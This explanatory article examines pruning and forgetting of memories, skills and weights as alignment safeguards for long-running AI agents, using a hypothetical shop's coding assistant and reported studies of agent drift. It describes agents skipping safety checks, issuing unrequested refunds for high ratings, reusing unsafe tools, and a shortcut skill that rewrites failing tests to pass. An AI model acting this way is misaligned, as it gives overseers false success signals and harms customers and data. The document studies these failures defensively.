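# Pruning and forgetting as alignment safeguards in AI agents that accumulate capabilities

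## What a long-running agent accumulates, and what it means to remove it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks in several steps using tools, such as a file system, a web browser or a program that runs code. Many agents start every task from the same blank state. A long-running agent keeps some of what it picks up across tasks or sessions, so earlier events affect its later behaviour. It may keep a note on a user's preferences, a script that worked last week, access to a new tool, or a change to the model itself. Removing such things is usually called pruning or forgetting. Some reasons for removing them are practical, since storage fills up and facts go out of date. Removal also matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, because an agent that behaves well at first may later learn something that makes it behave badly.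 Removing what it learned may restore the good behaviour.

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to keep nothing. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting state, describes an agent that resets between tasks as safe in a narrow sense but useless for work that runs over weeks. Once an agent keeps anything between tasks, a clean prompt and properly authorised tool calls no longer guarantee good behaviour, because the fault may be in something it stored a month ago.

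### How an agent comes to keep something

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the learning process as a loop. The agent observes its surroundings and acts towards its current goal, leaving a record of what it did. It then receives feedback, such as a passed test, a user's correction or a score from a program. The agent or the software around it uses the record and the feedback to propose candidate updates, such as a note to save or a script to file. A selection rule picks one candidate or none, and a final step commits the choice to storage. The agent starts its next task from the resulting state.

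Chen and colleagues divide the agent into four parts: the model's parameters $\Theta$, its memory and context $M$, its tools and skills $T$, and its workflow rules $W$. Together these make up the agent $A_t$ at step $t$. If $\delta_t$ is the selected update and $U$ is the step that commits it, the next agent is $A_{t+1} = U(A_t, \delta_t)$. The selection rule weighs an estimate of the update's usefulness and a check on whether the agent may adopt it. They keep these separate because a shortcut's success on one task is evidence only that it is useful. If the check omits a relevant constraint, an update that is both useful and harmful can pass even without an attacker.

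### Where the agent keeps it

A hypothetical coding assistant is in its third month of work on an online shop's software. In its third week, deployments kept failing because of a bug in the migration check, which tests that database changes will not damage existing data. A developer told the assistant to skip the check, the deployment went through, and the assistant saved a note to skip the check when deploying because it is unreliable. Someone fixed the check a few days later, but nobody changed the note.

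The note sits in the assistant's memory, a feature that commercial assistants also have. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes how the company's coding agent carries knowledge from one session to the next through instruction files that people write and notes that the agent writes for itself from their corrections and preferences. GitHub's *Copilot Memory* describes an assistant that stores facts and preferences and deletes any that go unused for 28 days, though the timer may restart when the assistant successfully validates and uses an entry. Such a timer would probably not remove the note about the migration check, because the assistant uses it at every deployment. Only the validation step could catch it.

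By the fifth week the assistant had also written a skill for deploying the shop. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) defines a skill as a reusable procedure that an agent can call later, whether a piece of code, a page of instructions or a small trained add-on to the model. The deployment skill contains the option that skips the check, because the assistant was using the note when it wrote the skill. In the seventh week it wrote another skill, for emergency releases, which calls the deployment skill. Both skills are descendants of the note. A descendant is an item written while an earlier item was in use, and it may carry the earlier item's influence.

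The tool set holds what the assistant can operate, here a deployment program and a database client with a password. The prompt and context hold the text the model reads as it works, including the conversation so far and the team's standing instructions, one of which tells the assistant to ask before touching customer data. That instruction doesn't guarantee that the assistant will ask. According to Anthropic, Claude treats both instruction files and its own notes as context, and a team that wants to block an action whatever the model decides needs a separate program that runs before the tool does. Any process that trims the context can also remove a safety rule stored there.

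Finally, an agent can accumulate habits in its model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose the shop's supplier retrains the assistant every month on sessions whose results developers accepted. Each of those deployments skipped the check, so the habit may now be in the weights as well.

People can read and edit some of these stores far more easily than others. In Li's comparison of skill systems, a person can inspect skills written as code or text and revise them without retraining the model. Skills trained into add-on weights generally allow neither, and people have to probe the model's behaviour to find out what they contain. Ding and colleagues note that an operator can delete a row from a database, but a weight matrix has no row for a single fact. A running session also has a cache of intermediate results, which people seldom look at, that lets the model avoid processing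 earlier text again.

Chen and colleagues observe that the same words carry more authority in some stores than in others, so being able to read an item is not enough to judge how much harm it can do. In the shop's case, "skip the check" began as a developer's remark about one bad afternoon. Saved as a note, it became advice for every session, and as a line in the deployment skill, it takes effect whenever the assistant deploys.

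### Four strengths of removal

In the twelfth week, a deployment damages several hundred customer orders. The team traces the damage to the skipped check and finds the note. "Removing" the note can mean at least four things.

The weakest way to remove a memory is to hide it, so that the assistant's searches no longer return it. In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, asking the agent to forget a memory stored in the cloud only downvotes it. To delete it permanently, the user has to go to the settings on GitHub. GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion scope and the Copilot CLI* (2026) describes a repository switch that works in a similar way. When an administrator turns memory off, the assistant stops storing and reading facts about the repository, but the existing facts remain stored.

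Retiring an item takes it out of active use but keeps a record of it. *EvoMoSkill* (2026), a system that manages an agent's skills, retires a skill after a sustained fall in its success rate and keeps the text as an inactive draft for later revision and re-evaluation. A retired item should return only when a person or a test readmits it, whereas a hidden item can return through a different query or a changed setting.

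Deletion erases the stored item. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from removing the item's influence, because erasing a source record or a memory entry does not by itself show that anything derived from it has changed.

The most demanding standard, set by *Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026), requires that the agent's future behaviour match that of "a twin agent that never observed the target", where the target is the removed item. The paper defines this standard formally and proves that running sessions can meet it under stated conditions. For weights, the equivalent is a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted examples. Xu and colleagues add that exact removal means matching the whole distribution of models that such retraining could produce, and that giving the same answers to a finite list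 of prompts is not enough.

Applied to the note alone, the four give the shop different results:

| What the team achieves | Can a new session read the note? | Does the deployment skill still skip the check? | Can the team look the note up later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | Not while the setting holds | Yes | Yes |
| Retirement | Not unless someone readmits it | Yes | Yes |
| Deletion | No | Yes | Only from a log or backup |
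| Match with the twin | No | No, unless the twin would have skipped it anyway | Only from a record outside the agent's reach |

The deployment skill damaged the orders, and it keeps skipping the check even after the team hides, retires or deletes the note. If the team retired that skill too, the emergency-release skill would call something that no longer exists, and the retrained model might put the same option into the replacement. The note and its date are the best clue to which skills the assistant wrote under the note's influence. If the team deletes the note before investigating, instead of hiding or retiring it, those skills will be harder to find.

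The twin differs from today's assistant by more than the missing note. Without the note, the assistant would have run the repaired check from the fourth week on, seen some of its own database changes fail, and perhaps learned to write better ones. Nobody observed that history, so someone has to reconstruct it. Xu and colleagues suggest replaying the record without the unwanted event while holding the other inputs fixed as far as possible. The twin also isn't necessarily well behaved, because it might have invented the same shortcut on its own when facing another broken check and another deadline. A perfect match with the twin therefore shows that the removal was complete, but not that the agent is now safe.

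### Two older roots

The twin standard comes from work on privacy and data. In 2014 the European Union's top court issued its "right to be forgotten" ruling, and by that October Google had removed more than 170,000 links to comply, according to Lehigh University's *New cybersecurity thinking, and a few well-placed calculations*. The ruling was part of the background to Cao and Yang's *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015), which gave the field its name, though they argued as much from security and convenience. One of their colleagues had lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the TV show *Jeopardy!*. The colleague deleted the search from his history but kept getting news about the show on his phone. Cao and Yang wanted systems to undo the effects of deleted data too, so that later operations would run as if the data had never existed. Their method rewrote a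 learning algorithm as a small number of sums over the training examples, from which an operator could subtract one example. For one malware detector this took less than a second, while retraining took over a day. Training a large language model does not reduce to a few sums, so the speed did not carry over.

The legal right to erasure that people now cite came a year later, in Article 17 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation. It lets people have their personal data erased on grounds such as withdrawn consent, with exceptions for legal claims, public health and several other purposes. The article covers personal data and links to or copies of it, but does not mention what a system has learned from the data.

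Skill libraries developed separately, and at first nothing was removed from them. In *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 played Minecraft by writing small programs. When a second copy of GPT-4 judged that a program had completed its task, the system added the program to an "ever-growing skill library" and later retrieved the five most relevant entries for each new task. Complex skills called simpler ones. The system had no step for removing skills, which was sensible in a game where a bad program wastes only in-game materials. *Skill-V* (2026) still describes existing self-evolving libraries as oriented towards growth, although Li's survey now lists pruning among ten standard operations on a library.

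### Why removal might keep an agent aligned

The main argument for removal as a safeguard is that it lets an agent learn without proof in advance that every lesson will stay harmless. A check before the commit step can only use the evidence available at the time, and the assistant's note was correct when it was saved. A team that can reverse mistakes can let the agent learn and repair what turns out badly. Ding and colleagues argue that an agent that can take in new lessons but cannot check or undo them accumulates risk even while its task scores rise. By their count, research focuses more on storing lessons than on reversing them, with 200 of the 435 works dealing with writing to a store, 66 with forgetting, and only 27 offering any form of rollback. Even 27 overstates the work on repair, because it combines restoring a stored fact, reversing a half-finished job, and undoing an outside effect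 such as a payment.

A smaller store is also easier to inspect. A developer can read 40 notes in an afternoon but not 4,000. If individually harmless memories can do harm in combination, as Chen and colleagues report, the developer also has to check pairs of notes, and the number of pairs grows from 780 for 40 notes to almost eight million for 4,000.

Ding and colleagues argue that machinery for reverting stored state is worth building where the state is both lasting and consequential, as with credentials or learned procedures. A sceptic might object that most stored state is disposable and that overwriting a wrong preference is easier, but Ding and colleagues accept this only for short-lived state. The shop shows why overwriting isn't always enough, since correcting the note to say that the migration check works again would leave the deployment skill unchanged.

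Removing an item can leave its effects in place, as it did in the shop, although both arguments for removal assume otherwise. It is also hard to show that the effects are gone. Chen and colleagues point out that one successful path is enough to prove that an attack works, whereas a claim of recovery has to cover the relevant places where the influence could become active again. They infer that copies, summaries and derived rules each need a separate check, and they found little research on repairing items derived from the original or retesting an agent after it resumes learning.

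The arguments also depend on someone being able to recognise a bad item. Chen and colleagues warn that a legitimate item can become unsafe when the agent reuses it more widely or for longer than its original conditions justified. The note about the migration check had no malicious wording and came from an authorised developer. A reviewer reading the memory store in the fourth week would have had little reason to question it, and would have been more likely to notice the problem by watching what the assistant did at the next deployment.

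## Checking whether accumulated experience has changed the agent's behaviour

Regular tests of the assistant's behaviour could have exposed the shop's faulty note before it did any damage. Teams also use such tests to find out whether there is anything to remove. The shop could have the assistant deploy a harmful database change in a copy of its systems, and the assistant would pass only if it ran the migration check. A full test set contains many such scenarios, called probes, for other things the assistant should not do, such as printing a password or changing customer data without asking.

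### The same tests on three versions of the agent

The team runs the probes on the current assistant, on the same assistant with its stores emptied, and on copies restored from dated backups (checkpoints). Everything else has to stay the same, including the model version, the surrounding software and the team's standing instructions. Emptying those instructions too would delete the rule about customer data, and the emptied assistant might look worse for that reason alone.

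Comparing the full assistant with the emptied one isolates the effect of everything it has stored. If it skips the check only when it has its notes and skills, something in them is responsible. Emptying one store at a time narrows the search, though the assistant would still skip the check without the shop's notes if it kept the deployment skill. The team can't empty a model's weights, so to test their effect it needs a copy of the model from before the monthly retraining. The emptied assistant has lost every useful lesson along with the bad one, so it is not equivalent to the twin that never saw the note.

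Checkpoints show when the behaviour changed. If the copy from week two runs the check and the copy from week four skips it, the team has two weeks of stored items to read instead of three months. The team should rerun the test on the old copies now, because a score recorded in week two may reflect an older version of the model. Each checkpoint should also include the full text of every store. Chen and colleagues point out that routine memory maintenance can change an item's attribution and permitted use, which a list of surviving items would not reveal.

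Counting incidents over time is a poor way to check whether accumulated experience has changed an agent's behaviour. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant on one Enron employee's mailbox, covering the 20 months in which the company approached collapse. Violations increased, but they also increased for an assistant with no memory, because the emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive.

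The researchers therefore rebuilt the memory every 200 interactions and ran the same 40 probes each time, with and without it. They attributed a violation to memory only if the answer without memory was safe and they could trace the unsafe content to something the assistant had retrieved. In a simulated medical practice and a simulated university registrar's office, the rate of these violations rose to roughly 30–50% for memory designs that search widely through old material. It stayed mostly between 10% and 20% for a design that favours recent entries. Most of the rise remained when the researchers shuffled the interactions, so the amount of stored content mattered more than its order. These percentages don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use, since the researchers chose some probes because they had caused violations in a pilot run.

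They also kept the assistant from saving its test answers, because saved answers would have changed the memory being tested. *MemEvoBench* (2026) instead deliberately stores each answer as a new memory over three rounds of related questions, to find out whether flawed answers bias later ones.

### How many runs it takes to tell drift from chance

An agent can pass a probe on Monday and fail it on Tuesday with nothing changed in its stores, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness and small differences grow over a long task. Suppose the emptied assistant acts unsafely in 5% of runs, and the team wants to know whether its stored state has raised this to 10%. The team accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of runs needed in each state:

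$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1 = 0.05$, $p_2 = 0.10$ and $\bar p = 0.075$ is their average, and 1.96 and 0.842 correspond to the chosen error rates. This gives $(0.730 + 0.312)^2 / 0.0025$, or about 435 runs in each state. The team would expect about 22 unsafe runs from the emptied assistant and 43 or 44 from the full one. With only 40 runs each, it would expect two from the emptied assistant and four from the full one, and about one time in four the full assistant would show no more unsafe runs than the emptied one, despite being twice as likely to act unsafely.

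Using the same scenarios in both states can reduce the number needed. If 3% of scenarios fail in both states, 7% only with the full stores and 2% only with the emptied ones, about 280 pairs are enough. But the team has to count the changes in both directions.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or skills with paired agents that could not. Over 3,435 attempts each, the self-modifying agents had 1,105 safety failures and the others had 833. Only the self-modifying agent failed in 514 cases and only its partner failed in 242, so counting just the 514 would have almost doubled the apparent effect. The difference between the two groups is far too large to be chance, but the tasks favoured this result because an automated search had been rewriting them to find ones that the self-modifying agent failed and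 its partner passed. The paper's more striking result, 316 failures in 720 tests for the self-modifying agents and none for their partners, comes from the tasks that this search settled on, so selection explains much of why the partners had no failures.

Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. A team that compares twelve weekly checkpoints with the emptied state, at a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, has about a 46% chance of at least one if the comparisons are independent. Dividing the permitted risk by twelve corrects for this but raises the requirement to about 760 runs per state. Repeating a few scenarios many times doesn't meet that requirement, because repeats show how consistently the agent handles those scenarios but little about how it handles others. Even zero unsafe actions in 435 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 0.7%, which would mean one unsafe deployment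 every seven weeks for a team that deploys 20 times a week.

### What changes along each route

The broadest before-and-after evidence comes from Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They call it "misevolution" when an agent's self-improvement goes in an unintended and harmful direction, and they tested four ways this can happen.

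To study changes to the model itself, the researchers examined models that had trained themselves by inventing and solving coding problems. One of them answered 64.0% of 400 harmful requests safely before this training and 59.5% after it. That difference of 18 requests could be chance, but all four models in the series gave fewer safe answers after training. On a set of more than 21,000 requests, each model's rate of safe answers fell by between 6 and 9 percentage points. The coding problems contained nothing harmful. When the researchers repeated the training and tested every ten steps, safety fell gradually.

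In one test of memory, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on 50 software problems for three rounds and distilled strategies from them. It then refused 87 of 160 requests for malicious code (54.4%), down from 159 (99.4%) before, a drop that chance cannot explain. However, the prompt that supplied the memories also encouraged the agent to use them on the current task, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the memories and that encouragement.

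A second memory experiment used 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The researchers wrote each agent a short history in which a tempting shortcut had earned high ratings. In one case, a customer only asks about the exchange policy, but the agent issues a refund because past refunds were rated highly. Seven leading models took the shortcut in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without the memories.

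Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, applied the same design to 11 newer models. The two teams share several researchers, so this is not an independent replication. In customer service, adding memories raised the rate of unsafe answers from 0% or 10% to 90–100% in ten of the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any field, with or without memories. In sales, the other ten gave unsafe answers in 40–80% of cases even without memories, where Shao and colleagues had found none. A team therefore has to test its own model with the memory emptied rather than rely on a baseline from an earlier study. Each field had only ten cases, so a single answer changes a rate by ten percentage points.

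The tool experiments gave agents two similar tasks in a row. An agent might write a tool for unpacking an archive, then receive an archive that could overwrite system files. Shao and colleagues found unsafe behaviour on the second task in 56–76% of cases, depending on the model, and Liu and colleagues found it in 24–56%. The later report gives a rate of 0% before self-improvement, but it counts only failures in which the agent reuses a stored tool, and an agent with an empty library has none to reuse. A fairer baseline would be the rate of unsafe behaviour when an agent has to write its code for the risky task from scratch.

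Both teams also offered agents popular open-source projects into which they had inserted malicious code. The best of the six models that Shao and colleagues tested refused 7.28% of these projects, and the newer models accepted 82–95%. This test measures how careless agents are about what enters the store more than how much they drift over time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had perfect memory results but accepted 86% of the projects and reused tools unsafely in 40% of cases, so passing the tests for one store is weak evidence of safety in the others.

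In one example of workflow optimisation, a program spent 20 rounds optimising the steps that a Qwen2.5-72B agent follows when it writes code. The winning workflow generated three answers and selected one, and a reviewer reading it would have seen nothing wrong. But the agent's refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the selection step favoured more complete answers, including more complete malware.

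Shao and colleagues also tried a remedy for each route:

| Route | Measure | Before | After | With the remedy | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Safe answers to harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% | Further safety training |
| Memory | Refusals of requests for malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | Telling the agent that memories are only for reference |
| Tool | Refusals of projects with hidden malicious code (best model) | No baseline | 7.28% | 69.0% | Telling the agent to check for safety first |
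| Workflow | Refusals of requests for malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | Telling the picking step to avoid unsafe answers |

No remedy restored the starting level in the cases that had one, and the gain from safety training was 13 requests out of 400, which could be chance. Reminders worked just as unevenly in tests by Liu and colleagues. One reminder cut GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe answers from 100% to zero in sales but left it at 100% in customer service. A warning about outside code reduced Gemini 3 Pro's acceptance of malicious projects from 95% to under 3% but made no difference to Seed-OSS-36B.

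None of these remedies removed anything. Emptying the coding agent's memory would restore its 99.4% refusal rate but make it worse at coding. It solved 60% of 50 software problems with the memory and 46% without it. A team that wants to keep that gain has to remove memories selectively.

### Why ordinary successes can make an agent less safe

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, 2026) let agents built on seven models collect experience only from harmless web and household tasks, then gave them harmful tasks from three benchmarks. Unsafe behaviour rose in all 21 comparisons, by 6–14 percentage points on a set of 100 browser tasks and by smaller amounts in most of the other comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rise on the browser tasks, from 17% to 23%, would be weak evidence alone. The agreement across models is stronger evidence, though they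 all faced the same tasks.

Their explanation is that stored experience favours carrying tasks out, because a record of a success shows how to complete a task but not when to refuse one. In one example, the agent's memories contain sensible advice to focus on the objects a task needs and to locate each one before using it. This advice doesn't help the agent recognise that it should refuse its new task, which is to pour water on an alarm clock and turn it on.

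To test whether longer prompts caused the increase in unsafe behaviour, the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's unsafe rate on the browser tasks rose from 37% to 51% with memories, but only to 38% with the substitute text. The substitute text elaborated on the system's instructions and added constraints, which may have made some agents more careful. Claude's unsafe rate on household tasks fell below its starting point with this text. The content of the memories still appears to cause most of the harm, and agents behaved worse when they retrieved more of them at a time.

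Part of the rise in unsafe behaviour comes from greater competence. Annotators examined household cases that had turned from safe to unsafe and attributed between 18% and 39% of them, depending on the model, to memories that had mainly fixed the format of the agent's output. In these cases, the agent had previously done no harm because it couldn't produce a valid plan. A team should therefore record refusals separately from failed attempts. If removing a memory only stops the agent from formatting a valid plan, the improvement will last only until the agent relearns the format.

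Accumulated experience can also make an agent safer. When Zhao and colleagues added memories of refusing harmful tasks, unsafe behaviour rose less, although the agent then completed fewer ordinary tasks. Liu and colleagues let agents rewrite their own core instructions over 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where many popular posts discuss security. They then gave one agent's rewritten instructions to four models and tried 30 attacks that hid commands in web pages. Fewer attacks succeeded against all four models. The largest drop was from 16 to ten, and the smallest was from one to none. The test is small, but it is a reason not to assume that erasing an agent's accumulated experience makes it safer.

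### One bad item or the whole mixture

If Zhao and colleagues are right, a hundred accurate records of harmless successes may still make an agent less safe. A reviewer could approve every record, and removing any one of them might change almost nothing, even though emptying the store would restore the earlier behaviour. Ding and colleagues describe a similar pattern for usefulness, in which the harm from repeatedly summarised memories depends on how much the agent has written rather than on any single entry. A team facing this drift would have to remove records in groups or let the agent retrieve fewer at once. The retrieval results support the second option, but Zhao and colleagues did not test how many successes an agent can safely keep.

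In other cases, a single event seems to have caused the change. Shao and colleagues ran a simulated customer service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. Its behaviour was stable until it collapsed at round 60. In the logs, the researchers found that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it came to associate refunds with good ratings. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by deleting the memory of that refund and running the agent again. Deleting it at round 100 might also be too late, because the agent could have stored many later refunds as successes by then.

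Al-Tawaha and colleagues found both causes acting together. They gave personal agents a saved workflow note that led the agents to expose passwords or other credentials, then surrounded the note with up to 20,000 tokens (word fragments) of routine developer notes. Violations became more frequent as the harmless material grew in all seven combinations of model and agent software. Removing the workflow note should stop this failure, while removing the surrounding material would only make it rarer.

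Sometimes the fault lies in how the agent uses an item. Shao and colleagues tested eight models on tool reuse. On average across the models, the stored tool was itself vulnerable in 34.5% of cases. In another 31%, the tool was sound but the agent applied it unsafely, so retiring the tool would not have fixed the problem.

Das and colleagues note that attributing a change in behaviour to one item requires comparing the current agent with one that differs only in that item. For the shop, that means running the probes on the full assistant with only the note removed, then only the deployment skill, then both. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes 435 runs per version, so checking 40 notes individually would take 17,400 runs. Few teams can do that many, so most need an easier way to judge which items to test first.

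## Choosing the signals that mark an item for removal

Signals that mark an item for removal include weeks without use and frequent task failures when the agent uses it. Researchers designed most of these signals to find items that don't help, so they can miss an item that is useful but unsafe. They may also lead to the removal of an item that looks useless but is the only thing preventing a rare accident.

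### The utility problem

The practice of pruning what a program has learned by its usefulness goes back to the 1980s. PRODIGY was a planning program that searched for sequences of actions, such as the moves that stack blocks in a given order. It learned control rules that ruled out some options and favoured others. Each rule saved search time when it applied, but PRODIGY had to keep checking whether it applied, and with enough rules the checking could cost more time than the rules saved. Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, required a rule's total benefit to exceed the total cost of checking it. Per decision, a rule is worth

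$$\text{utility} = (\text{average saving} \times \text{frequency of use}) - \text{average cost of matching}$$

A rule that takes one millisecond to check and saves 50 milliseconds at one decision in 100 has a utility of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 milliseconds per decision, so PRODIGY would be faster without it. Only about 20% of the learned rules passed this test, according to Zito-Wolf's (1991) review of Minton's book *Learning Search Control Knowledge*.

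PRODIGY's estimates of each rule's saving were rough. Gratch and DeJong (1992) pointed out in *COMPOSER* that each estimate came from a single example and ignored how rules affected one another. The resulting planner could be ten times slower than the original. Solving every problem with and without each rule would have given better estimates but taken too long. Their own system recorded where a candidate rule would have applied, without applying it, and calculated how much search it would have avoided.

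Speed was also the wrong measure for some systems. Smyth and Keane (1995), in *Remembering to Forget*, studied programs that solve new problems by adapting stored solutions. They warned that the usual deletion policies would keep such programs fast while gradually and irreversibly reducing their competence. PRODIGY's rules restated knowledge it already had, so losing one only slowed it down, but a stored solution, like a safety rule, may be the only one of its kind.

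### Signals from the usage log

Disuse is the easiest signal to collect, because the team only has to record when the agent last selected each item. Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, tested it on agents that attempt the same machine-learning or programming task 50 or 100 times and save lessons along the way. Their rule deletes a lesson if the agent doesn't select it for five consecutive attempts. In one setting, 31 lessons remained at the end of a run, compared with 312 in an unpruned library. Across six combinations of model and benchmark, the rule improved results by 4.1% on average. But each task had its own library, which started empty, so the experiments didn't test whether the rule would delete lessons that an agent needs again only after weeks of unrelated work.

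How often lessons go unused also depends on the model. In these experiments, gpt-oss-120b selected six or seven lessons per attempt, while the stronger gpt-6-sol selected about one every two attempts. At that rate, gpt-6-sol makes at most three selections in five attempts, so only about three older lessons can survive at any time, however good the others are. A team that switched to a stronger model could lose most of its library within five tasks.

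*Cortex* (Giampieri, 2026) describes a tool that tests a coding agent's skills and rules and never deletes an item without evidence that the item reached the agent. In Giampieri's experiments, the agent saw the descriptions of some skills on every turn of 198 attempts but never opened those skills. Most of the effect came from rules that the software inserted automatically. An unused item may therefore contain good advice that the agent never read.

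A team can also record how tasks turn out when the agent uses an item. *SkillMentor* (Bao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) deletes a skill when fewer than 5% of its retrievals end in a successful task. *HyperSkill* (2026) adds a minimum number of retrievals and a score that also reflects how few steps the agent took. Such rules need only a log and a judge of success, but they inherit the judge's biases. Their main weakness is that they credit or blame an item for everything else that happened in the task. For example, a skill that the agent consults only for difficult migrations will have a poor record even if it helps.

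An item's value can also change. In *EDGE* (2026), which trains agents on simulated household tasks, one entry advised against repeating a movement that had no effect. Its score fell to −0.085, just above the −0.1 at which the system would have deleted it. The score later rose to 0.452 as this kind of repetition became the agent's main mistake.

*Self-Evolving Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Tool-Augmented Spatial Reasoning* (Tian, Wang et al., 2026) combines both signals. Its rule removes an item if the agent has used it at least five times and more than 40% of those uses failed, or if the agent hasn't used it for more than 100 tasks. The rule multiplies the 40% and 100-task limits by $w = 1 + 0.5\,T/(1+T)$, where $T$ is the number of tasks since the item joined the library. Because $w$ approaches 1.5 within a few tasks, an idle item lasts about 150 tasks, and an established one can fail almost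 60% of the time without being removed. The five-use minimum prevents removal after a few unlucky failures, but it doesn't apply to the idle limit.

Some systems also delete items to save space. *BrainMem* (2026) aims to keep about 20 guidelines and prunes the lowest-scoring ones when it has more than about 30. The score is 0.7 times the success rate plus 0.3 times a usage term that reaches its maximum after ten successes. A guideline that succeeded in its only use therefore scores 0.73, while one that failed in ten of 50 uses scores 0.86. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a hard limit on size removes the lowest-ranked items however little evidence there is against them.

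### Running the agent without the item

Repeating the same tasks without an item gives better evidence of what the item contributes. *SkillBrew* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) replays tasks in which the agent retrieved a skill, leaves out only that skill, and averages the differences in score. The paper notes that these replays take a lot of compute and that skills retrieved together affect one another's results. For example, if the agent has two copies of a skill, leaving out either one changes nothing because the agent uses the other. Both copies then look worthless, and a team that deleted both would lose the skill altogether.

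A gain near zero can also mean either that the model no longer needs the skill or that it fails the task with or without the skill. *Beyond Gain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found both cases in a study of 1,251 skills and four models. One published rule retires a skill if it changes the score by less than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each of the four models, applying this rule with one task per skill removed more than half of the skills with which the model still failed.

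Wang and colleagues propose retiring a skill only if the model scores at least 0.8 without it. They trust that score only if the skill helps some other model on the same task, since otherwise the task may not need the skill. For safety rules, their test is a better signal than measured gain, because it would show whether the agent still asks for confirmation without the rule that requires it.

Comparing runs with and without an item can also miss harm, because an item can only cause a failure on a task that the agent would otherwise have passed. When Giampieri gave Cortex three deliberately harmful rules, Cortex tested them on tasks that the agent mostly failed already. One rule made the agent fail a task it had passed without the rule, but the test was inconclusive for all three. Cortex left them out of the library without flagging them as harmful.

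### Similarity, origin, safety tests and reports

Checking for redundancy requires no task runs. Software turns each item's text into a list of numbers and calculates how similar two lists are, with 1 as the maximum. When Tam and colleagues merged new lessons with existing ones at a similarity of 0.8 or more, results improved by 2.2%, about half the gain from deleting unused lessons. They found that merging could blur the conditions under which a lesson applied. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) used three filters, one of which removed memories with a similarity above 0.92, and success on household tasks rose only from 40.0% to 40.4%. The memory held only hundreds of episodes, so duplicates weren't yet much of a problem. Two items can also have similar wording but differ in an important way, such as a skill for deploying to the test server and one for deploying to the live server. And when two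 items are copies, their similarity doesn't show which is out of date.

Provenance, the record of where an item came from, lets a team select items by origin. The shop could remove everything the assistant wrote while the migration check was broken, or everything it took from one untrusted web page. This is easy if the software records each item's source when it saves the item, but the record is hard to reconstruct later. Chen and colleagues add that some of the links between an item and its sources are lost when the item is summarised. A trusted source is also weak evidence that an item is safe, since the shop's faulty note came from an authorised developer.

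Of these signals, only a safety test of the item in use is aimed directly at harm. The team runs the probes with and without the item and counts unsafe actions. This takes a lot of resources and covers only the situations in the test set. Wang and colleagues list seven published retirement rules, none of which depends on a safety test. Six use gain, success or a similar score, and the seventh leaves the decision to a trained model.

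People can report problems that no test covers, such as a refund that went to the wrong customer. Cortex logs developers' corrections and uses those that recur to write new instructions, but not to choose what to remove. In Giampieri's trial on a real open-source project, corrections were rare and none recurred, so Cortex wrote no new instructions. A lack of reports can mean that an item is fine or that nobody is checking. Reports also favour visible annoyances, because people notice every confirmation request that interrupts them but don't see the mistakes these requests prevent.

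### Three items in one library

Suppose the shop's library contains three more items. The figures, like the shop, are invented, and they cover the assistant's last 200 tasks.

- **A shortcut.** When a test fails, the assistant changes the expected result to whatever the program now produces. It has used this skill in 60 tasks, and the log counts 57 of them as successes because the tests passed.
- **A confirmation rule.** Before deleting customer records, the assistant shows a developer the list and waits for approval. The rule applied once, 180 tasks ago. The developer saw that the list was wrong and refused, so the log counts the task as a failure.
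- **A stale duplicate.** This is an old copy of the instructions for restarting the test server, with an address that no longer works. The assistant has used it ten times, most recently 30 tasks ago, and failed seven times.

| Signal | Shortcut | Confirmation rule | Stale duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused for five tasks | Keep | Delete | Delete |
| Success rate below 5% | Keep (95%) | Delete (0%) | Keep (30%) |
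| Error rate and idle time combined | Keep | Delete (idle) | Delete (70% errors) |
| No gain on ordinary tasks | Keep | Delete | Delete |
| Similarity of 0.8 or more | Keep | Keep | Delete this copy or the newer one |
| Provenance | Delete, if the record shows that it came from a task where the assistant altered a test | Keep, if the record shows that the team wrote it after an accident | Delete, if the record shows a newer version |
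| Safety test | Delete, if a probe checks for altered tests | Keep, if a probe involves deleting records | Keep |
| A person's report | Delete, if a reviewer notices | Delete, if someone complains about the interruption | Delete, if someone reports the old address |

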